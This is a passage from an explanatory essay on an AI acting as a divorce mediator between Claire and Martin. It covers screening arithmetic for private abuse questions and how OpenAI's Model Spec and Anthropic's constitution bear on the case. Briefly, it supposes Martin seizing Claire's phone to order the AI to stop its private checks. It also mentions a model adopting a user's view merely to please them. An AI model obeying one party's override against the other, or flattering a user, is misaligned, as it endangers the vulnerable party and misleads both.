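The private question is also a second test. Take the 114 flagged couples in the second column, and suppose that half of the abused parents describe the abuse when the AI asks, while 5% of the other couples give an answer that seems to describe abuse. That makes eight correct disclosures and about five misleading ones. After a worrying answer, the probability of abuse is now about 62%, which could justify separating the parents or finding Claire an advocate. After a reassuring answer, it falls only to about 8%, because the other eight abused parents said everything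 was fine. A "no" from Claire should therefore not stop the AI from asking again later, or from offering every parent a helpline number.

This arithmetic assumes that abused parents who are easy to flag are just as likely to disclose as other abused parents, which may well be false. A parent whom Martin has coached might pass both tests. The system's accuracy would probably also vary between groups of users. Among a million couples with the lower rate of abuse, the test would miss 4,000 abusive relationships and wrongly flag 98,000 others. Reporting those 98,000 couples to the police would be catastrophic, whereas asking them an unnecessary question would be a nuisance.

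### What developers ask of their models

No published rule for general-purpose models settles Claire's case directly, but some come close to one of the three policies. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced that OpenAI had reorganized the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

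Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency and risks paternalism. This resembles Bush and Folger's view. But OpenAI also wants the model to consider how people might respond to information they lack or a chance to think more carefully. For example, if someone may regret sending an angry email, the model can raise the point and help them reflect, but should not treat its prediction as a decision they have already made.

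In Claire's case, this would rule out the second policy and let the AI do more than the first allows. It could tell her what the pension might be worth and ask whether she wanted time to think. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases, and Claire's case is difficult. The email's sender has one set of intentions, which may change overnight, but a mediator has two users who want different things, and the AI can't choose between them by being faithful to what people intend.

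OpenAI treats harm to other people more firmly. Its *Model Spec* (2025) already had a red line against facilitating violence, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines are unchanged. In the new version, minimizing harm also means accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. This rule is more relevant to a man who wants help with a persuasive message, though a model could foresee the consequences only if he described the situation honestly. OpenAI also tells its models not to adopt someone's perspective merely because that person seems to want to hear it, so they should be a little less inclined to accept Martin's account of his marriage.

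OpenAI's rules could cause trouble in a house where one person controls another's phone. Under these rules, models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, while keeping private information private. But a model can keep Claire's questions from Martin only if it can tell the two of them apart. The rules also let users override some defaults. If reminders to reflect are among those defaults, Martin could take Claire's phone and tell the AI to stop asking whether she is sure. An AI mediator should not let one message from a party's account switch off its private questions.

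According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. A model with good judgment might notice that Claire's reply was odd even if nobody had written a rule about concessions. But a parent deciding whether to reveal abuse needs to know beforehand whom the AI will tell and whether it will continue the mediation. For those two questions, a fixed rule that both parents can read is safer than good judgment.

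A published rule is only a statement of what a developer intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Other AI models judged compliance, and the tested models are now old. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) has since presented OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec. For mediation, it would be useful to add test conversations in which one parent gives way for different reasons, and to check whether the AI asks privately and what it then reveals to the other parent.

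OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also state that they are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". A human mediator who uses ChatGPT to draft Claire and Martin's agreement must therefore still screen both of them if the applicable standards require it.
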